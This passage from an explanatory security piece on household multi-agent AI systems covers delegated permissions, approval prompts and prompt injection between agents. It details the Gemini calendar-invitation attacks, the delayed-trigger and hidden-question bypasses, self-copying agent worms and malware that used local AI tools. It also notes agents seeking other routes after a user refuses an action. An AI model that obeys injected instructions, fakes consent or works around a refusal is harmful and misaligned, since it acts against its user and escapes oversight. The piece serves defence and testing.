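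Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original signature throughout the chain, or using a permission that its holder can only reduce. With the first method, the phone signs its grant with a private key that the cloud agent doesn't have. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, are an example of the second:

```
tag 0 = HMAC(hub's secret key, "home controls")
tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "heating only")
tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "until 15:00")
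```

The hub gives tag 0 to the phone. The phone adds "heating only" and passes on that text with tag 1. The cloud agent can add a time limit and calculate tag 2, but it can't remove "heating only", because that would require tag 0, and HMAC can't be reversed to recover tag 0 from tag 1. The hub recalculates the tags from its own key, which no other device needs. A thief who copies a macaroon can still use it within its limits, unless one of those limits ties it to the owner's key.

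### Harm from two permitted actions

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do harm by combining them. If the cloud agent may read the user's inbox and may message the airline's agent, a hostile email could get it to send the inbox to the airline's agent. Muruaga therefore adds forbidden combinations to each permission. A scope has four parts: resources *R*, actions *A*, kinds of data *D* and forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent passes work to another, a gateway outside the model calculates the new scope:

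```
new scope = (R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
```

When an agent passes on authority, it can only narrow the first three parts and add to the list of forbidden combinations. The gateway also keeps budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions. Whatever earlier agents in the chain have used counts against a new agent's budget, so splitting the work among more agents doesn't reset it.

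Before each action, the gateway checks six things: the agent's identity; the scope, forbidden combinations and budget; whether the request belongs to the current session; whether a high-impact action has an approval; whether the gateway can log the action; and whether the action fits the task the user declared.

Muruaga tested the design on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of prompt injection attacks. In both tests, Muruaga assumed that the attack had already succeeded against the model. In AgentDojo, for example, Muruaga's software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The results therefore measure the gateway's resistance to attacks rather than the model's.

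| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: other unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most direct-harm attacks got through because they needed only one permitted action with harmful values, and the gateway doesn't check values. For example, an agent allowed to set the heating could set it to 30°C unless the hub has its own limit. The results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%.

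The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points when simulated approvals were available and by 13.9 points without them. In the errand, a rule against reading mail and then contacting outsiders would stop the cloud agent from reading the airline's email and then asking the airline's agent about it. The user can declare that the task needs both actions, but this again allows the sequence that the rule blocked.

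Muruaga's basic threat model assumes that an attacker controls only one participant in the chain (the orchestrator, another agent or a tool server) and never the gateway, the login service, the approval service or the log. Muruaga argues that if several agents are compromised, the limits on each agent's scope still hold, as do the bans on certain combinations of actions within one session. But the gateway doesn't track actions across sessions. In one of Muruaga's tests, it let an attacker read data in one session and send it in the next.

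The assumption that the gateway is safe is weak for a household, where the gateway also stores the logins and no security staff monitor it. Agents from different makers may also use different gateways, and then neither gateway handles both halves of a forbidden combination.

### When to ask the user

Scopes and budgets can't settle every case, so some actions need the user's approval. Muruaga decides which ones with a score for each action, a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. Actions above a threshold need an approval, which works once and only for the exact action and values. As an invented example, suppose all three weights are equal and the threshold is 0.5:

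| Action | Irreversible | Reach | Sensitivity | Score | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn heating off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | No |
| Unlock the front door | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Delete one family photo for good | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.43 | No |

As the photo shows, when scores are summed, low scores for reach and sensitivity can outweigh a permanent loss. It would be safer to ask about every action that nobody can undo, whatever its total score.

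The timing of questions also matters, because the user can't answer during the flight. She should settle the foreseeable ones before take-off. She might approve moving one meeting to any free time that afternoon and forbid any action involving the door.

People may be reluctant to commit themselves in this way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action, a second saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

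| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Actions beyond the task that didn't run | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved most of what the agent requested. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task. People had approved 133 of them at the time, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

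It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Its members saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. This counted as going beyond the task, but a real traveller might welcome it. The other group's result is more worrying, because people approved 46% of the actions even though the model had flagged all seven.

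### Approving without reading

Many users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. These reports show how approval fails, but not how often, because people seldom report a prompt that worked.

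Repeatedly clicking "approve" doesn't prove that a user trusts the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. An agent therefore shouldn't treat 20 approvals of calendar changes as permission to make the next one without asking.

### What an approval prompt should show

A careful user can still approve something harmful if the approval prompt shows only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

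They recommend showing the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and links to the evidence. For the errand, such a prompt might look like this:

```
You said:   "Give the airline only my flight number."
Action:     Send trip.txt to the airline's agent
Effect:     The airline would receive text from your private messages.
Evidence:   11:02 read messages  >  11:03 wrote trip.txt
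```

The exact action and the evidence should come from software that records what the agent did, because an agent that has followed a hostile instruction may misreport its actions.

Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
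|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of stating the effect is less certain. When the display stated the effect, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than with the full log, after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Stating the effect also didn't help when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with either display.

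Even with the best display, participants who knew their job was to review requests approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. In everyday use, attacks would be much rarer and the user might be boarding a plane, so she would probably pay less attention. Twelve decisions are also too few to show how people respond after months of prompts. The detailed display takes twice as long to read as the short one, which is another reason to save it for the few actions that need it.

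The prompt must also state the effect correctly. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the prompt looks thorough but omits the most important fact. When the monitor was used to block actions automatically, it reduced the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Software should therefore block what the user has clearly forbidden, and she should decide only the cases that her instructions leave open.

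An agent that is refused permission for an action may look for another way to reach the same result, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. If the user refuses to let the cloud agent unlock the door, it might ask her partner's agent to do it. Her refusal should therefore bar every agent working on the errand from producing that result. The hub can enforce this for the door if every command to the lock goes through the hub.

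## Stopping hostile instructions from spreading between trusted agents

The hub can enforce a ban on unlocking the door because it recognises every command to the lock. Heating orders are harder to judge because the cloud agent is supposed to send them, so a hostile email can get it to send one that breaks no rule.

### From the inbox to the thermostat

Suppose the user is on a flight on a cold Friday and her partner is at home. The cloud agent checks her inbox for news from the airline. A stranger sends her an email that looks like a flight update but contains a hidden instruction to turn the heating off.

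1. The email provider delivers the message. The stranger used his own address, so the sender checks pass.
2. The cloud agent fetches the email, and its model reads the hidden text along with the user's request.
3. The model writes an order to turn the heating off at 13:00.
4. Ordinary software adds the task, the next message number and an expiry time, signs the order with the cloud agent's key and encrypts it for the hub.
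5. The gateway passes on the order without being able to read it.
6. The hub decrypts the order. The signature, recipient, number and expiry time are all correct, and the phone's grant allows "heating off".
7. The hub sends the command to the thermostat over its encrypted Matter session, and the house gets cold.

Every check worked, because the stranger influenced the agent before it signed anything. The signed fields don't record why the agent asked to turn the heating off. A gateway also can't scan encrypted messages for hostile text, so any check on what a message means has to happen at the sender or the receiver.

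The stranger gains more if the hub runs its own language model and accepts free text. The cloud agent might then send the hub a summary of the email that still contains the hidden instruction. If the hub's model follows the instruction too, the stranger can use the hub's permissions, including its control of the lights and the door.

### The Gemini calendar study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out attacks like this in *Invitation Is All You Need!* on Google's Gemini in its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, all of which people were already using. In each, an orchestrator passes work to separate agents for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Home. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

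For the attacks on the home, they put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation:

1. Google Calendar adds the invitation to the victim's calendar, if the victim's settings allow invitations from anyone.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent returns the titles to the orchestrator, whose model reads the instruction.
4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator has the Google Home agent carry out the attacker's command.

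This let the researchers open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights in an apartment. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. The researchers used this to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, and to send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

The paper lists 14 scenarios, but the evidence for them varies. It describes a worm as an extension of the email theft but doesn't report one spreading. For disinformation, it relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It doesn't report how many attempts each attack took, so it shows that the attacks can work but not how often.

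Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car security standard. The impact is the highest of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Under their definitions, the boiler attack comes out like this:

```
equipment      3   (a laptop)
expertise      2   (a computing graduate)
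opportunity    3   (any time)
knowledge      2   (the victim's email address)
preparation    3   (less than a day)
interaction    2   (a common request, such as reading out events)

average = 15 / 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or more counts as "very likely"
```

A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the victim; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm |
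| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; turning on lights; locating the victim |
| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high or above, although the paper gives 73%. The ratings are also fairly coarse. Almost every attack counts as very likely, so even a moderate impact produces a "high" rating. Turning on the lights, which the victim can easily undo, therefore gets the same rating as revealing the victim's location.

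### Why the instruction waits

Google had already tried to stop agents from triggering one another by letting only the orchestrator start an agent and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator still had to read each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the hostile title.

Delayed triggering gets around a check on what the assistant does immediately after reading outside text. The hostile text tells the assistant to act only after the user says something she is likely to say later, such as "thank you". Because the action then follows her message, it looks like something she requested.

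In the household, an email that the cloud agent reads on Thursday could therefore affect an order on Friday. A check of only the latest message would miss the connection. Software has to track outside text for as long as it remains in the conversation, a summary of the conversation or the agent's stored notes.

### Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before the paper came out, Google added more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of links, and classifier models that try to detect hostile instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to confirm that the fixes worked.

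The researchers also estimated the effect of a different set of protections, including stricter separation between agents and limits on how many tools can run in a row. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, specialist knowledge and months of work. This lowered the likelihood score to 7/6 (about 1.17), and they rated no scenario above medium. But these are their own estimates, and they didn't repeat the attacks. The score is also just below the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely", so one more point on any factor would have moved it up a category.

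SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Yair soon got past Google's fixes. He put the hostile text in a message that Gemini's voice assistant would read from the phone's notifications. The old delayed trigger failed in every attempt. Yair worked out by trial and error that the new check probably compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last question. He then got Gemini to ask a harmless question along with a second one about opening a window, which was in a form the user wouldn't hear or understand. When she said yes to the harmless question, the check treated her reply as consent to open the window.

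With this method, Yair regained control of windows, lights and a boiler. He could also save false information in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task, which the earlier attacks hadn't achieved. He reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google sent the researchers its statement about the first fixes. Google confirmed in November that improved classifiers stopped the new attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside research.

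The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes another calendar attack, which the security company Miggo disclosed in January 2026. When a user asked Gemini about her schedule, a hostile invitation made Gemini copy a summary of her private meetings into a new event. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. Google has fixed this flaw too. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack showed that Gemini could still be manipulated despite the changes made after the first study.

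Google blocked each attack the researchers reported, but twice someone found another. Yair's result also shows a weakness in asking for confirmation through the assistant itself. Hostile text can change the question, so a separate program should display the question.

### Spread between agents and spread between devices

An attack can affect several devices without infecting them. The boiler in the Gemini study carried out a hostile command, but only the agents handled the text of the instruction, so the boiler couldn't pass it on.

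Hostile text can also carry an attack from one app to another on the same device. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares the Zoom attack with the stages of ordinary malware. The attack enters through the invitation and then moves from Gemini to Zoom. It persists only because Gemini may read the invitation again whenever the user asks about her calendar.

Shared memory could carry an attack to other devices. Gemini's long-term memory belongs to the user's account, so SafeBreach warns that a hostile message read on a phone could affect what Gemini does on the user's tablet or smart speaker. Yair showed that an attacker could change the memory, but SafeBreach presents the effect on other devices only as a possibility. If the household's agents share a notes file, it needs as much protection as their messages, because an agent can read hostile text from the file without receiving a message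 that the hub or laptop could check.

Malware also spreads between devices by copying software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments in which an AI model did the copying. In four of five trials, a very large model moved through eight simulated Android devices and set up a smaller model on each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The devices had deliberately exposed connections, and the large model ran elsewhere because it didn't fit on them. The small models that did fit couldn't complete the sequence. Anthropic thinks small models could gain this ability within months, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Blocking hostile emails would do little against this threat, because the model gets in through an exposed connection.

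### Prompts that copy themselves

A hostile instruction can spread by itself if an agent follows it and copies it somewhere another agent will read it. Morris II, an early demonstration, spread this way between email assistants.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a more persistent version on OpenClaw with its default settings. An infected agent works like this:

1. It receives a hostile message, link or skill, which is an add-on with instructions for a particular job.
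2. It writes the hostile instructions into a settings file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
3. It follows those instructions each time it restarts.
4. It sends them to other agents in its group chats.

The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five language models. The rate was 82% when it spread through a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace. In other tests, the attack passed through up to five agents in a row. It tended to weaken along the way when models had to rewrite the text, because they changed its wording. Links avoided much of this weakening because each agent fetched the same page. An adapted version infected Hermes Agent, a separately developed system, at similar rates.

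Whether such an attack keeps growing depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches. If it exposes *k* others and a fraction *p* of them become infected, it infects *k* × *p* on average:

```
k = 1:   1 × 0.63 = 0.63   the spread tends to die out
k = 2:   2 × 0.63 = 1.26   the spread tends to grow
k = 3:   3 × 0.63 = 1.89   it grows faster
```

The 63% comes from a laboratory test and may be quite wrong for other agents, so this is only an illustration. In the errand, the cloud agent sends messages to the laptop agent, the hub agent and the partner's agent, so *k* could be 3. If the laptop and hub agents accept no free text, *k* falls to 1.

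In other tests, hostile instructions spread through files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that moved between different agent systems through stored files, using text designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing. Security Arsenal's *AI Agent 'Mind Viruses'* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL spread instructions among six simulated coding agents through shared files. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy got Microsoft Copilot to copy hidden instructions from one Word document into the next. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI's automated attack-testing system also found self-copying instructions, though OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tools.

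All of these were demonstrations by researchers. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes a real attack that used some of the same methods. An attacker used instructions hidden in a title to compromise cline, a software package, so that it installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 machines. The attack did real damage, but Lemmer-Webber doesn't count it as a worm because it didn't spread from one agent to the next.

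### How the defences compare

The household could stop the hostile email at several points, and each defence misses something different.

| Defence | In the errand | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Software marks the email as outside text | Instructions that the model follows despite the label |
| Separate planning model | The model that plans the errand never reads the inbox | A false arrival time |
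| Structured fields | The hub receives a number and a time, but no sentences | A harmful value in the right format |
| Rules on the device | The hub rejects 30°C, whoever asks | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
| Filters | A program scans the email for hostile instructions | Wording the filter doesn't recognise |

**Source labels** can be read by the model or enforced by ordinary software. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, wrapping each email or tool result in tags and instructing the model to distrust what is inside. This adds little overhead and leaves the agent's other abilities mostly intact, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. In the second approach, software keeps the labels and blocks any action that outside text influenced. A hostile email can't change that rule. However, the errand depends on a delay notice from outside,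 so a strict rule would also stop the agent from moving the meeting when the flight really is late.

Labels that the model reads have performed badly in tests where attackers adapted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The defences included spotlighting (a form of labelling) and several filters. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, so a low rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety.

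**A separate planning model** keeps outside text from changing the plan. CaMeL, a design from 2025, would handle the errand roughly like this:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the arrival time.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

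A hostile email can make the second model return the wrong time, but it can't add a step that unlocks the door. Rewording the email doesn't help the attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That loss is moderate, but Neelou and colleagues, who are promoting their own alternative, point out that developers also have to restructure the application and accept more delay and higher token costs. The design suits the errand because the user knows the steps in advance, but it would suit a request like "do whatever my partner's email asks" much less well.

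**Structured fields** protect the next agent. If the hub accepts only a few values, each in a fixed format, the cloud agent can't pass on a hostile paragraph. A free-text summary is a poor substitute. Rewording reduced the spread in AgentWorm, but the later cross-platform attack used text that could survive it. Structured fields are less flexible, since the cloud agent can't make a request that the format's designer didn't foresee. Because the protection comes from the format itself, counting the possible messages is a better way to assess it than measuring the success rate of a fixed list of attacks.

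**Rules on the device** apply regardless of what the model has read. In AgentWorm, OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which restricts what the agent's tools can reach, stopped the attack completely. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined turned on the controls that could break the cycle of infection. The rules need to cover values as well as actions, because most of the direct-harm attacks in one of Muruaga's tests got past the permission gateway by putting a harmful value into a permitted action. The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Muruaga assumed in the tests that the model had already obeyed the attacker, so more persuasive wording wouldn't have changed the attack results.

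**Filters** are the easiest defence to add to an existing agent, and Google's classifier stopped the attacks Yair had reported. But hostile text can look ordinary. Çıtak (2026) notes in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Miggo's attack used natural-language instructions. An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A stricter filter would catch more but also block more genuine emails, perhaps including the one about her flight.

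Bruce Schneier argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025), much as David C did, that there is no way to block prompt injections as a class with current language models. The adaptive attacks support him for filters and labels read by the model, but a household may still be able to limit the damage. A filter is still useful for reducing the number of attacks that get through, but the hub should be built on the assumption that some will.

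### A hub that accepts only a temperature and a time

Suppose the hub takes heating orders from the cloud agent in this form only:

```
temperature:   a whole number from 5 to 22 (°C)
time:          hours and minutes, today
```

The order travels inside the signed and encrypted message described earlier, and the hub still runs all the usual checks on it. A short ordinary program then reads the two fields, and no language model on the hub sees them. The program rejects the whole order if a value is missing or out of range, or if the message contains anything else.

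| Order from the cloud agent | Hub's response |
|---|---|
| 18°C at 12:20 | Accepts it |
| 30°C at 12:20 | Rejects it because the temperature is too high |
| 18°C at 12:20, with a note from the airline | Rejects it because there is no field for a note |
| Open the window | Rejects it because there is no field for windows |
| 5°C at 13:00 | Accepts it, even if a hostile email prompted it |

A heating order combines one of 18 temperatures with one of the 1,440 minutes in a day, which makes 25,920 possible orders. That is less than 15 bits, and two ordinary letters take 16, so a heating order can't carry a hostile sentence to another model. Of the three attacks on the home in the Gemini study, this design would stop the ones on the windows and the lights. An attacker could still turn the heating on, but only up to 22°C.

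The last row of the table is the attack from the start of this section, and the format doesn't stop it. A house at 5°C is miserable for her partner and could be dangerous for a baby or an elderly relative. The hub could use a higher minimum, say 17°C, whenever someone is at home. It would need a reliable signal that someone is there, such as a button by the door, because a message from the cloud agent isn't enough.

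The opposite attack, heating an empty house to 22°C, would cost the user about $6 more per day if it used an extra 20 kilowatt-hours a day at 30 cents each. An attacker could also switch between 5°C and 22°C every few minutes, which might wear out the boiler. A limit of four changes a day would prevent that, but the attacker could then use up all four and block the genuine order to warm the house. Changes that her partner makes at the thermostat should therefore never count towards the limit, and they should override the cloud agent's orders.

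A false arrival time is harder to catch. If the email claims a six-hour delay, the cloud agent may order 18°C at 18:20 instead of 12:20. Both orders are valid, and the hub has no information about when the flight lands. The cloud agent could get the arrival time from the airline's flight-status service and use emails only as a reason to check it. This helps as long as the service is correct.

The limits must also apply to every other route to the thermostat, such as Google Home. The cloud agent must not be able to change them, so the hub should accept new limits only from the user's phone or the hub's own controls. The hub should reply to the agent only with "accepted" or "rejected", which is enough for the task. An attacker could use a report of the current temperature and recent manual changes to infer whether anyone is at home.

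Other messages in the errand can use the same approach. The delay notice needs only a flight number and an arrival time, and the note to her partner can be a landing time that his agent inserts into a fixed sentence. His reply may need free text, because he may want to write that his mother is collecting her instead. The model that reads his reply should have no tools and should only show her what he wrote.

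## Testing the system and cutting off a compromised device

A rule such as "the model that reads his reply has no tools" protects the user only if ordinary software enforces it. She can check this by trying to break each rule with her own devices and harmless commands before she relies on the system for a real trip. She should repeat the tests after every update to the gateway, the hub or the agents.

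### An acceptance test for the household

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired device | Connects an old tablet that has no pairing and orders heat | The gateway refuses the connection | An unknown device ID and no new session |
| Copied token | Copies the laptop's token to the tablet and connects | The gateway refuses, because the tablet can't sign with the laptop's key | The laptop's token with a missing or wrong device signature |
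| Replayed command | Records message 17, "heating on", turns the heating off by hand, and sends the message again | The heating stays off | Number 17 already used |
| Widened scope | Adds "unlock the door" to the cloud agent's grant and sends that order | The door stays locked | An action missing from the phone's grant |
| Hostile calendar entry | Adds an invitation whose title asks for 30°C | The hub rejects any such order, even if the cloud agent sends one | The entry the agent read, the order it sent and the limit it broke |
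| Offline hub | Disconnects the hub, orders heat, and reconnects it after the order expires | The agent reports the order as unconfirmed, and the hub discards it | No acknowledgment, then an expired order |
| Removed phone | Removes a spare phone while it is connected, then sends an order from it | The session closes, the order fails, and the phone can't reconnect without approval | The removal, the closed session and the refused order |

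A rejection is good evidence only if the right check caused it. If the tester replays message 17 after six minutes, the hub may reject it because it has expired, leaving the check on message numbers untested. The tester should therefore replay it within its five minutes, and again after restarting the hub. The widened grant needs the cloud agent's genuine signature, or the signature check will reject it first. This test deserves particular care because widening the scope was the only one of 15 attacks that succeeded against the system built by Donno and colleagues.

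Each test should end by confirming that a valid command still works, because a crashed hub would also fail to carry out hostile commands. The tester should check the thermostat and the door as well as the log, because the log shows only what the software recorded, which may differ from what the devices did.

For each order, the log needs the time, the sender's device ID, the task, the message number and the result of each check. It doesn't need tokens or message texts, which would make the log worth stealing. The agents shouldn't be able to edit it.

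### How many times to run each test

The hub's heating program gives the same answer to the same order unless its stored data has changed. It accepts only 25,920 different orders, so a script could try them all on a test copy, along with values just outside the limits, such as 4°C and 23°C. Repeating a test adds little unless the stored data, such as the clock or the record of used numbers, has changed.

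A language model may respond differently to the same calendar entry on different runs, and a small change in wording can matter too. Suppose the tester tries 100 hostile entries and the cloud agent obeys none. If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, then:

```
chance of no failures in 100 trials = (1 − p)^100

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%
```

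An agent that fails 3% of the time would still pass the whole test without a failure about once in twenty attempts, so the result rules out only failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. A stranger who sent 50 such entries to an agent with a 3% failure rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At the same confidence level, ruling out failure rates above 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 2,995.

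Even these figures cover only entries like the ones in the test. Testing a hundred copies of one sentence shows only how the model handles that sentence. An attacker who can see the agent's responses will keep changing the text until something works, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did. The old results may also no longer apply if a company replaces the model behind an agent.

It is therefore better to test the calendar attack in two parts. In the first, the tester repeats the attack with varied text to estimate roughly how often the model obeys. In the second, the tester assumes the model has obeyed and sends the harmful order directly, signed with the cloud agent's key. The hub should reject this 30°C order every time.

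### Malware that used the owner's AI tools

None of the seven tests checks whether another program on the laptop can start the agent, as malware in Nx packages did in August 2025. Nx is a set of software development tools that its maker distributes through npm, a public registry of software packages. According to *S1ngularity*, the company's own account by Strumpflohner, attackers stole a publishing token on 26 August and published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours. When installed, these versions searched the computer for sensitive data and tried to use AI tools already on it, including Claude and Gemini, to help. They uploaded what they found to public pages on GitHub, a site for storing code.

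The attackers didn't have to supply or pay for a model, because they used genuine AI tools running under the owner's account. The hub would likewise have difficulty telling whether an order from the laptop agent was legitimate, because a valid signature doesn't show which program asked the agent to send it.

The AI part of the attack often failed. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that, in the cases it examined, about half of the victims had an AI command-line tool installed, and the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because, by default, it could work only in certain folders. A household can rely more on folder limits like this than on refusals, which varied from run to run and with the attackers' wording.

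Most of the damage came from ordinary code that took login tokens directly. More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. GitHub removed the public pages, but that didn't stop anyone who had already copied the tokens. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the removal. In a second phase, attackers used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. The share of working tokens fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked them in bulk.

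An eighth test is to have a harmless program on the laptop start the agent and request a file outside the agent's permitted folder. The request should fail, and the log should record which program made it.

### Recovery after a stolen phone

Suppose a thief takes the user's phone while it is unlocked. The phone is the orchestrator, so it has sessions with the other agents, has given them permissions and may have orders waiting. She can recover from the laptop in this order:

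1. **Isolate the phone.** She blocks its device ID at the gateway and the hub, and locks it through the phone maker's lost-device service. The lock can reach the phone only while it is online, so she shouldn't have its mobile connection cut off first.
2. **End its live sessions.** This includes sessions with the gateway, the cloud agent, her email and her calendar.
3. **Revoke its keys and tokens.** She also removes the phone from the access lists of the thermostat and the lock, because a Matter controller can command them without going through the gateway. The Wi-Fi password needs changing too.
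4. **Cancel the permissions it passed on.** The cloud agent may still have the phone's grant to control the heating.
5. **Change any group keys.** The thief can still read old messages stored on the phone, but not new ones.
6. **Discard queued tasks.** An order that the phone signed before the theft may be waiting for the laptop to wake.
7. **Inspect shared memory.** The thief could have added a false note, a skill or a scheduled task that other agents will read later.
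8. **Pair again.** If she paired the new phone before step 7, it might read the thief's notes.

Steps 1 to 3 are urgent because the thief may be using the phone. Step 7 can take longer if the agents stop acting on the shared notes in the meantime.

She should practise with a spare phone, partly to confirm that the laptop has the rights to do all this. If the stolen phone is the only device that can remove others, she will have to reset the gateway.

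### A session that outlived its token

The OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-53843 shows why revoking a token isn't enough. It worked like this:

1. The owner revoked a paired device's node token, which should have stopped it from acting as a node.
2. Another session from the same device stayed open, with a permission related to pairing.
3. Through that session, the device could get its node access back without a new approval.

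If the stolen phone had such a session, the thief could have regained access even after the owner saw the phone's token disappear. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.26* (2026) classifies the flaw as insufficient session expiration and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. The flaw didn't let strangers pair a new device. On 17 June 2026, only a day after VulnCheck published the record, CISA listed exploitation as "none".

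OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.26. In an advisory listed in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, OpenClaw recommends that anyone who revoked a node token on an older version restart the gateway, then remove the device and pair it again. If a phone was stolen, its owner would restart the gateway and remove the phone but not pair it again.

If she ends the sessions while the tokens still work, the phone may log in again. The block in step 1 should prevent this. If the gateway can't block a single device, she should revoke the tokens first, then restart the gateway and check that the phone is no longer in the list of sessions.

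### Orders already on their way

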